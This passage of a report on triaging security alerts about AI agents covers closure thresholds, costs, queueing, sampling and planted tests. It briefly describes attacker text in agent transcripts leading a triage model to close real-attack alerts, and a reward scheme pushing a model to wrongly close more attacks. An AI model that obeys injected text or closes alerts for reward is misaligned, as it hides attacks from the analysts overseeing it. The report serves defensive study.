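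The results improved when a fixed policy limited what the model could close. Rare, severe warnings and cases with a risk of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts. Gemini 4 judged the rest and could close a case only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Canale also used better grouping in this version, which made a large difference by itself. In three simulated runs, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The other 25 depended on the model, which closed none of them. The model also cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

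In three new runs, the model missed 4 of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it, so the perfect result was partly luck. The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day on 200 people, far more than a real company would expect.

A model's stated confidence is a weak safeguard. Canale trained several small models on examples that all had a confidence of 0.9, and the models then output 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence threshold had no effect.

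### Why closing needs stronger evidence

A wrong escalation costs an analyst a few minutes, but after a wrong closure nobody may look at the alert again. If *p* is the probability that an alert is a real attack, *R* is the cost of reviewing it and *M* is the cost of missing an attack, closing is cheaper only when:

*p* < *R* ÷ *M*

If a review takes 10 minutes and a missed attack causes 5,000 hours (300,000 minutes) of extra work, software should close an alert without review only if the chance of an attack is below 1 in 30,000. The table starts from odds of 1 in 5,000 and uses the invented likelihood ratios from the comparison of deployment changes and compromises.

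| What the software finds | Chance of a compromise | Close? |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment event that fits | 1 in 35,000 | Yes |
| No suspicious chain of events, in complete logs | 1 in 47,500 | Yes |
| No suspicious chain of events, in logs with gaps | 1 in 8,600 | No |

Finding nothing can therefore justify closing an alert only if an attack would probably have left a trace where the software looked. The language models in Tsegai and colleagues' study rarely had reason to assume this. A deployment event that fits the alert doesn't always justify closing it either, as the earlier example with a new credential and a large transfer showed.

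The reward used in training can also favor closing alerts that should be reviewed. Canale gave a small model 1 point for closing a harmless alert, half a point for sending an attack to review, and nothing for sending a harmless alert to review. Closing an attack lost it 1 point. If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* points on average and sending it to review earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher when *p* is below 40%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types. Afterward, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it, and a heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

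### What happens when people check the verdicts

Having an analyst confirm each closure may not catch the machine's mistakes, because the analyst may simply agree with it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft triage agent with 167 security analysts, who each judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, a few of which Bono had deliberately made wrong. When the agent labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of those analysts missed the attack, compared with 17% of analysts working without the agent. The analysts knew that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

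Analysts were more careful when the agent called an email malicious than when it cleared one. When it wrongly called an email malicious, they were not significantly more likely to make the same mistake than analysts without the agent. A person is therefore a better check on a machine's escalations than on its closures. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts should not spend time on emails the agent has cleared. A SOC could also have someone check a few of those emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

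In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts skip every email it has cleared. Skipping those emails accounts for 83% of the gain. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the figure was 3.1.

Other trials also found benefits, but on different tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) reports that analysts using software from Dropzone AI finished investigations 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. The trial randomly divided 148 participants into two groups, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Its alerts were simulated and already escalated, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025),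 so the trial provides little evidence about closing harmless ones. In a smaller experiment, *ContextBuddy* (2025) found that one round of AI guidance raised accuracy from 65.4% to 86.5%, but an iterative version brought no improvement.

When analysts at the university SOC consulted the assistant on a case, they reused its findings in more than 90% of the closing reports. Banstola and colleagues estimate that its most frequent users saved 30–50% of their time, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. The assistant attached screenshots of its lookups, which made its findings easier to check. But reuse doesn't prove that the findings were right, and Bono's result suggests that analysts may readily accept a wrong "harmless" verdict.

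### Whether the results apply to agent alerts

None of these studies tested alerts about AI agents. Mistaking a search that finds nothing for proof that the activity was harmless is probably a risk with any kind of alert, but the error rates for agent alerts could be very different.

The cause of an agent alert is often in a transcript or a change record. The models that Tsegai and colleagues tested could search only security logs and a list of machines, though the researchers say a later version of the test could add change records. With a good release record, software might close many agent alerts more safely than the models in that test closed ordinary alerts.

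Classifiers that rely on past decisions may do worse. Nearly every alert about an agent's first contact with a domain is harmless, so a classifier could learn to close all of them, including the one that reports a theft. AACT also records a past investigation rate of zero for any type of alert that a customer has never had, the same value as for a type that analysts always dismiss. The time since the last such alert may help it distinguish the two.

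AACT and Canale's system also benefited from attacks that raised several alerts. In the first three runs, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but every attack still had another alert open. A hijacked agent that sends one email with its usual tool may raise only one alert, and closing that alert would hide the whole attack.

### Protecting the triage system

A triage model reads text that an attacker may have written, such as a file name, an email or a web page. This risk is greater with agent alerts because the transcript may contain the text that misled the agent. Canale found that such text could get a model to close an alert about a real attack, even though the model had instructions to treat every field as untrusted.

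Restricted permissions limit the damage a triage assistant can do. The university's assistant can call only a fixed set of functions, which check the values it supplies. It can read records but not change them, so an investigation that goes wrong wastes time but doesn't alter other systems. The assistant can still recommend closing the wrong alert, so a SOC also needs to control which alerts the system may close.

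Software can make that decision using structured fields instead of free text. These could include the release number, the amount of data sent, the tables the agent read and whether the network refused the connection, all taken from records the agent can't edit. Numbers and yes-or-no values are safest, since an attacker may be able to choose a file name or web address. A language model could still read the transcript, but its findings should only be able to raise an alert's tier.

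A policy that first decides which alerts the model may close also helps. In a test of Canale's complete system, a simulated attacker tried to hide seven attacks by repeatedly adjusting its text, but hid none of them. In two cases the model closed the targeted alert, but another alert for the same attack stayed open. Seven attacks are too few to support a reliable conclusion.

Containment should normally be a person's decision. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact actions by AI agents. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, typically within 9 minutes, but about two of its 16 actions each day hit harmless activity. When a person reviewed every alert, containment took about 29 minutes but stopped 32 attacks. A SOC can get some of the speed of automatic containment by approving a few narrow measures in advance and letting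 a fixed rule trigger them.

### What software may do in each tier

| Case | Software may | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Info-only, with a confirmed cause | Close the alert and save the evidence | Whether a sample of closures was correct |
| Info-only, with no confirmed cause | Add context and queue the alert for working hours | Whether to close it |
| Attack attempt | Group the attempts, open a ticket and message the analyst on duty at once | Whether to limit the agent or lower the tier |
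| Active attack | Page the commander at once and apply measures approved in advance | Any further containment, and when to restart |

Software should close an alert only if a legitimate cause explains the whole deviation, a record that the agent can't alter confirms that cause, the relevant logs are complete, and there is no sign of hostile input or a forbidden action. An outside update released in the past few days shouldn't count as a confirmed cause, since attackers have repeatedly hidden malicious code in updates. If the software can't tell whether an alert meets these conditions, it should queue the alert, or escalate it immediately if the agent could do serious harm.

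At the hypothetical furniture shop, software could have closed the alert about the courier tool, because the shop's release notes explained it. The software would have grouped the refused requests for payment data and messaged the analyst. When a request succeeded, a fixed rule could have blocked the agent's outgoing email without waiting for a language model to assess the request, and the customer records might never have left the shop.

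## Setting thresholds and checking closed alerts

A SOC that lets software close alerts has to decide how unlikely an attack must be for an alert to be closed without human review. It also needs a way to find out how many of the closed alerts were attacks.

### The cost of looking and the cost of missing

The rule for closing alerts without review can also be stated in money. Escalating an alert is worthwhile when *p* > *C* ÷ *L*, where *p* is again the chance of an attack, *C* is the cost of a review and *L* is the loss that a prompt review would prevent.

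If a review costs $50 and the avoidable loss is $500,000, the limit is 50 ÷ 500,000 = 0.01%, or one in 10,000. In the earlier invented example, an agent alert had odds of 1 in 5,000 before anyone looked at the details. That is twice the limit, so under this rule analysts would review almost every alert that lacks a confirmed cause.

Cheaper reviews lower the limit further. *From Hype to ROI* estimates the full cost of an analyst in the United States at $59 to $101 an hour, depending on seniority. Ten minutes of a junior analyst's time costs about $10, which lowers the limit to 1 in 50,000. An analyst would then review even an alert that a release explains, because its probability of 1 in 35,000 is above the limit.

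The threshold for paging someone depends on the extra damage from waiting until morning and the cost of waking them. If waiting would add $20,000 to the damage and waking someone costs $200, a page is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1%.

*From Hype to ROI* also uses the cost of a miss to limit automation. If automated triage saves $1,000 a day and a missed attack costs $500,000, automation saves money only if it causes fewer than one extra miss every 500 days. The study's simulations assume that staff catch every wrong answer, so they do not estimate how often automation would miss attacks.

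### Ranking alerts when time is short

The cost rule assumes that a SOC can always buy another review. On any given day, though, the team has a fixed number of hours, and reviewing one alert means leaving another. Analysts should therefore rank alerts by the expected loss they avoid per minute, where *t* is the length of the review:

value per minute = *p* × *L* ÷ *t*

The figures below are invented.

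| Alert | Chance of attack | Avoidable loss | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent keeps trying to read a forbidden table | 2% | $300,000 | 30 | $200 |
| Support agent contacts a new domain, and no release fits | 0.1% | $200,000 | 10 | $20 |
| Coding agent runs a long series of unexplained commands | 0.2% | $300,000 | 60 | $10 |
| Help-page agent calls an unfamiliar tool | 0.1% | $5,000 | 10 | $0.50 |

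An analyst with 40 minutes left should check the top two alerts. The coding agent is more likely to be under attack than the support agent, but its alert takes six times as long to check.

The threshold is then the value of the last alert the team has time for, so it rises on busy days. An analyst costs roughly $1 to $1.70 a minute. If the team regularly runs out of time while alerts worth $15 a minute are still waiting, hiring another analyst would pay for itself.

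The ranking is more reliable than the probabilities behind it, because halving every probability leaves the order unchanged. The order becomes wrong when the SOC underestimates the risk from only one kind of agent. The SOC should rank alerts only within a tier, because a completed crossing needs immediate containment.

Better ranking can help a team find many more attacks without reading more cases. In Canale's simulation, a team that read only the ten highest-ranked cases each day found 46% of attacks when the system passed risk between linked accounts and machines, compared with 25% when it used rules with exceptions for known harmless activity.

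### A day with 500 agent alerts

Suppose a company receives 500 alerts about its agents each day. This is a high number, as *From Hype to ROI* reports that the median organisation receives about 100 alerts of all kinds a day. The minutes in the table are the study's estimates for low-, medium- and high-severity alerts, which match the three tiers only roughly.

| Tier | Alerts a day | Minutes each | Analyst hours |
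|---|---|---|---|
| Info-only, closed by software | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Info-only, reviewed by a person | 108 | 10 | 18 |
| Attack attempt | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Active attack | 2 | 60 | 2 |
| Total | 500 | | 35 |

Seven analysts working eight-hour shifts provide 56 hours, so alerts take up 62.5% of their time. Without the software, the other 360 alerts would add 60 hours.

If the two active-attack alerts arrive at random times, the commander gets an average of 0.67 pages per eight-hour night and at least one page on 49% of nights. That is a heavy burden for one person, and many of the pages will probably be about unsafe use or mistakes.

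#### Why the night shift struggles first

Ten of the 30 attack-attempt alerts arrive at night, which gives the one analyst on duty five hours of work in an eight-hour shift, or about 63% of capacity. Brigida (2025), in *How to Measure SOC Efficiency and Performance (Lessons from the Frontlines)*, warns that decisions get much worse once a team is using more than about 70%. Brigida runs SOC operations at Expel, which monitors other organisations' systems, but gives no data for that figure.

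Brigida uses Kingman's formula, a standard result about queues, to monitor capacity. It shows that delays grow well before an analyst is fully busy. For one analyst, with alerts arriving at random and review times that vary widely, the formula reduces to:

average wait ≈ ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × *t*

Here ρ is the share of the shift that alerts take up, and *t* is the average review time of 30 minutes.

| Volume | Hours of work in the shift | ρ | Average wait |
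|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 62.5% | 50 minutes |
| 20% more | 6 | 75% | 90 minutes |
| 50% more | 7.5 | 94% | 7.5 hours |
| Double | 10 | 125% | Keeps growing |

(The 7.5 hours is a long-run average, which the queue would not reach within one shift.)

Attack attempts need immediate investigation, but they already wait 50 minutes on average. A second night analyst would cut the wait to about 3 minutes, or to 19 minutes if the volume doubled. Real alerts often arrive in bursts, so actual waits could be longer.

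#### What happens when volume doubles

Doubling the alert volume creates 70 hours of work a day for a team with 56. If analysts deal with the two urgent tiers first, they have 22 hours left for 36 hours of info-only reviews. They would leave 84 alerts unread each day, or nearly 600 a week. The commander would get at least one page on 74% of nights.

Accuracy can also fall. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one system detected while raising at most ten false positives a day dropped from 62% to 32%, because ten times as much harmless activity could trigger false positives.

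### Adding up risk before raising an alert

One way to reduce the alert load is to add up weak warning signs, as Canale's system does, and alert only when an agent's total risk passes a limit. The main choice is how fast the risk decays. When Canale lengthened the half-life from 1 hour to 24 hours, false positives rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

Suppose a busy agent produces a harmless sign of weight 0.3 every four hours. With a six-hour half-life, its risk never rises above about 0.54. With a 24-hour half-life, it climbs to about 0.80, over the alert limit of 0.7, so the agent keeps setting off alerts for normal work.

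A short half-life helps a patient attacker. With a six-hour half-life, two signs of weight 0.5 that arrive a day apart bring the risk to only 0.52. A SOC could keep a second risk total that decays over weeks and review it during working hours.

Canale also gave less weight to rules that fire often:

*w* = *s* ÷ (1 + *f* ÷ 10)

Here *s* is the strength of the sign and *f* is the number of times its rule fires each day. A sign of strength 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if the rule fires 90 times. This discount produced 30 false positives a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount, and found the same share of attacks.

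The discount can hide attacks when harmless new activity is common. After Canale added 300 harmless new programs a day to the simulation, the detection rate for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. Agents that contact new domains all day could make first-contact alerts equally useless. A SOC should not apply this kind of discount to strong evidence, such as a successful read of a forbidden table.

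Adding up risk for each agent separately can still miss an attack spread over many agents. If 40 agents each issue a suspicious $500 refund, no single agent stands out, but the company loses $20,000. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a shared budget that counts possible losses across all agents acting for the same person or organisation. In a controlled study, checks on single actions let groups of agents exceed the risk limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept every run within the limit as long as each action's possible loss was estimated correctly, but how to make those estimates remains an open problem.

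### Capping harmless escalations

A SOC can also decide how many harmless alerts its analysts can handle and set the threshold to match. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors for AI agents, expresses this as:

maximise R₁(*t*) subject to R₀(*t*) ≤ α

R₁ is the share of real cases that raise an alarm at threshold *t*, R₀ is the share of harmless cases that do, and α is the cap.

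A cap on the overall share of harmless alerts that are escalated does not limit the share within each group of agents. Suppose 450 harmless alerts come from coding agents and 50 from payment agents. A 10% cap allows 50 escalations, which could include every harmless alert from the payment agents.

The cap should also apply to the combined output of all detectors. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, found that seven detectors with a 10% cap each would together send 47% of cases to review.

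If a cap on false alarms is too strict, a detector may raise no alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested warnings that an agent was about to fail its task, with a 10% limit on false alarms. In 25 of 48 runs, the system gave no warnings. Its scores fell into a few broad levels, and so many successful tasks reached the top level that warning even at that level would have exceeded the limit. A SOC that sets a cap should check that each detector still raises some alerts.

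#### A comparison of three methods

In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (November 2026), Ghifiardi and Rachman compared three triage methods under a different cap, which allowed at most 10% of the alerts sent to analysts to be harmless. They used 74,909 alerts from an Indonesian telecoms company, all of which analysts had already judged. Many alerts looked identical to the software, so the researchers sorted them into 503 groups and, for each method, escalated the 32 groups it ranked highest.

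| Method | How it picks alerts | Harmless share |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Learns from rewards for good decisions | 0.0% |
| Autoencoder | Learns what harmless alerts look like and flags the rest | 0.7% |
| Isolation Forest | Flags alerts that are easy to separate from the others | 4.1% |

All three met the cap, but the zero is doubtful. The researchers later gave analysts 3,027 alerts from the reinforcement-learning method's top 32 groups, and only 43% of those alerts were threats by the study's own labels. When this method ranked alerts individually, half of the alerts it escalated were harmless.

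The other two methods depended on one field, the monitoring system's classification of the alert, which almost revealed the analysts' verdict. Without that field, 87% to 88% of the alerts the two methods escalated were harmless. At a second organisation, where the fields had different meanings, both methods did slightly worse than picking alerts at random.

A low harmless share is also a poor measure of missed attacks. Isolation Forest's largest selection was only 4.1% harmless, but it contained 25.7% of the threats.

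About half of the telecoms company's alerts were threats, so it could keep harmless alerts to 10% of those its analysts saw. If 1 in 5,000 alerts were a real attack, the company with 500 agent alerts a day would have one attack every ten days. Under the same 10% cap, its analysts could see only one harmless alert for every nine attacks, or one every 90 days. A daily limit on harmless alerts, such as the ten that Canale used, suits agent alerts better.

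### Tuning a noisy rule without blinding it

A few rules usually cause most of the analysts' work. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examined 30 million alerts from two customers of a commercial SOC. A minority of rules produced most of the alerts, and the vast majority of rules never fired. Rules caused significantly more unnecessary work if they relied on indirect signs of an attack, repeated the same alert without limit or treated failed and successful attacks alike.

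The quickest way to deal with a noisy rule is to switch it off. Ndichu and colleagues list such blanket suppression among the habits of overloaded analysts, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Exceptions are safer, but they can also hide attacks. In Canale's simulation, adding exceptions to one set of rules cut its false positives from about 4,300 a day to 62, but the share of attacks it found fell from 69% to 60%.

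Take the rule that fired when Codex used certutil to download Python. The two exceptions below would both stop those alerts.

| | Too wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Anything a coding agent starts | certutil, started by Codex |
| Destination | Any | python.org |
| File | Any | An installer with Python's valid signature |
| Machines | All | Developers' laptops |
| Effect | Delete the alert | Record it without adding it to the queue |
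| Owner | Nobody | The engineer who manages coding tools |
| Expiry | Never | 90 days |

The wide exception would also hide a hijacked agent downloading malware. The owner answers questions about the exception and decides whether the company still needs it. When the exception expires, the alerts return unless the owner renews it. Ninety days is only a suggestion, and a tool that changes every week may need a shorter period.

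Before adding an exception, an engineer should run it on last month's alerts and on records of past attacks to see what it would have hidden. According to *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021), Expel has an automated check that warns staff if a change would remove many other alerts. Agents should not be able to edit the list of exceptions.

Grouping alerts can also hide an attack. If the software allows only one alert per agent per hour, an alert about a harmless download at 10:00 could suppress one about a transfer to a stranger at 10:20. The limit should apply only to repeats with the same agent, rule and destination. The grouped case should also keep each alert's time, file name and data volume, because one unusual entry may be the only sign of an attack.

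Some rules are not worth keeping, even with exceptions. Britain's NCSC recommends that SOCs set hard limits on false-positive rates when deciding whether a rule is suitable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*. But a noisy rule may be the only one that detects a particular attack, so an engineer should look for a replacement before removing it.

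### Estimating how many attacks were missed

#### Random samples of closed alerts

The most direct check is to review a random sample of closed alerts. If reviewers find no attacks among *n* alerts, then with 95% confidence the true attack rate among closed alerts is below about 3 ÷ *n*, as with Intezer's 73,000 alerts. To rule out a rate of 0.02%, a SOC needs 3 ÷ 0.0002 = 15,000 reviews that find no attacks. At ten minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours and cost about $150,000.

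Actual quality checks are much smaller. Peters and Hencinski report that Expel reviewed 20 of about 500 alerts a day and accepted up to four defects in each day's sample, such as a wrong step in an investigation. At that pace, 15,000 reviews would take 750 days. A SOC with defects in a fifth of its closed alerts would still pass this check on 63% of days. The check can reveal careless work, but it is far too small to show that missed attacks are rare.

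Intezer's analysts recheck a random 5% of all alerts, as Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, explains. A sample of this kind limits the number of missed attacks in a simple way. If a SOC rechecks a share *f* of *N* closed alerts and finds nothing, the upper bound on the total is:

*N* × 3 ÷ (*f* × *N*) = 3 ÷ *f*

With a 5% sample, up to about 60 attacks could remain, whether the SOC closed 10,000 alerts or a million.

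These bounds hold only if reviewers recognise every attack they see. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' study recognised 79% of real threats, and at that rate, a SOC would need about 19,000 reviews instead of 15,000. Reviewers can disagree widely. When three analysts in Ghifiardi and Rachman's study judged the same 2,000 alerts, they escalated 62%, 24% and 17%, and their agreement was no better than chance. A SOC should have two people review some of the alerts, without seeing the original verdict or each other's answers.

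#### More reviews for risky agents

A SOC can make better use of its reviews by concentrating on alerts about agents that could do serious harm. For example, a SOC that closed 10,000 alerts last month and has time to review 500 could concentrate on the 1,000 about agents that can issue refunds or read customer records.

| | Reviews of risky agents | Upper bound if none are attacks | Reviews of other agents | Upper bound if none are attacks |
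|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 50 | 6% | 450 | 0.7% |
| More for risky agents | 300 | 1% | 200 | 1.5% |

With the second plan, the SOC has to weight its findings. One attack found among the risky agents' alerts represents about 3 in that group (1,000 ÷ 300), while one found among the other agents' alerts represents 45 (9,000 ÷ 200). The SOC should never stop checking the other agents' alerts entirely, because it may be wrong about which agents are risky.

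#### Planted attacks

Reviewing closed alerts cannot reveal attacks that raised no alert, such as four of the 11 that Yang and colleagues studied. A SOC can run test attacks to find these gaps in detection. For example, a tester might hide instructions in a customer's email and see whether anyone notices the agent sending fake records to an address the company controls.

If the SOC catches 45 of 50 planted attacks, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 78% to 97%. If its true sensitivity were 78%, it would have only about a 2.5% chance of catching 45 or more. If its true sensitivity were 97%, it would have about a 2.5% chance of catching 45 or fewer. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 85% to 94%.

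The result can help estimate how many real attacks the SOC missed. If the SOC confirmed nine attacks last year, a sensitivity of 90% suggests it missed one, and 78% suggests two or three. This assumes the planted attacks were about as hard to detect as real ones, which is difficult to ensure. Canale's complete system found 61% of attacks in its main test but only 17% of attacks of types held back during tuning. Some planted attacks should therefore come from people who did not write or tune the rules.

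Dave Chismon of the NCSC recommends both red teaming and purple teaming, according to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*. In red teaming, testers attack without warning the SOC. This is closer to a real attack, and only an unannounced test shows whether a tired analyst would respond in the middle of the night. In purple teaming, testers work openly with the defenders and can cover more attack methods in the same time.

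For each missed test, the SOC should record what went wrong, because each problem needs a different fix. The detector may have raised no alert, an exception may have hidden the alert, or the software or an analyst may have closed it.

#### Tracing incidents backwards

After a confirmed incident, the team can list every earlier alert about the same agent, credentials, destination or input, with its tier and the reason someone closed it. For the furniture shop, the list would include the 9:05 alert about the courier tool and the eight refused requests. OpenAI's list of warnings before the Hugging Face break-in is a real example.

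Brigida counts an incident with only one alert as a near miss, because a single wrong decision would have hidden it.

Hindsight can make an early alert look more useful than it was. Before moving similar alerts to a higher tier, the team should count how many harmless alerts look the same. If there are 400 a month, investigating each for 30 minutes would take 200 hours a month. Tracing also misses attacks that nobody discovered, so it cannot replace sampling or planted tests.

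### Measures worth reporting

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC believes the only measure worth reporting outside the SOC is how long it takes to detect and respond to attacks. Managers can track ticket counts for their own use, but analysts judged on how fast they close tickets have a reason to dismiss alerts instead of investigating them.

Real attacks on agents are too rare to provide these times regularly, so most of the data would have to come from planted tests. A few other measures can show whether each tier is working.

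| Tier | Measure | How people can game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info-only | Attacks found in a random sample of closed alerts, with the sample size and upper bound | Choose easy alerts, or agree with the first verdict | Let software pick the sample, and hide the verdict |
| Attack attempt | Time from alert to a recorded decision, including the slowest 10% | Close alerts early, or downgrade the difficult ones | Count the verdicts that someone later reversed |
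| Active attack | Time from the crossing to containment | Start the clock when an analyst notices | Take the start time from the logs |
| Active attack | Share of pages that needed immediate action | Stop paging for unclear cases | Report it with the share of planted attacks that led to a page |
| All | Share of planted attacks caught | Warn staff, or repeat familiar attacks | Use outside testers and new methods |

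Detection times should also account for missed tests. If a SOC detects 45 test attacks in 20 minutes on average and never detects the other five, the 20-minute average leaves out the five that matter most. The SOC could instead report the share of all 50 attacks that it detected within 20 minutes.

The accuracy of closed alerts is especially misleading. If 1 in 5,000 alerts is an attack, software that closed every alert without looking would be right 99.98% of the time. Tsegai and colleagues recommend reading accuracy alongside the share of attacks closed and the share of alerts sent to analysts.

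None of these measures works well for ranking individual analysts. Brigida's best analyst spent longer on incidents than anyone else on the team but spotted threats fastest, sometimes declaring an incident within ten minutes of a low-severity alert. Another analyst closed few alerts because they were training colleagues and handling the most incidents.
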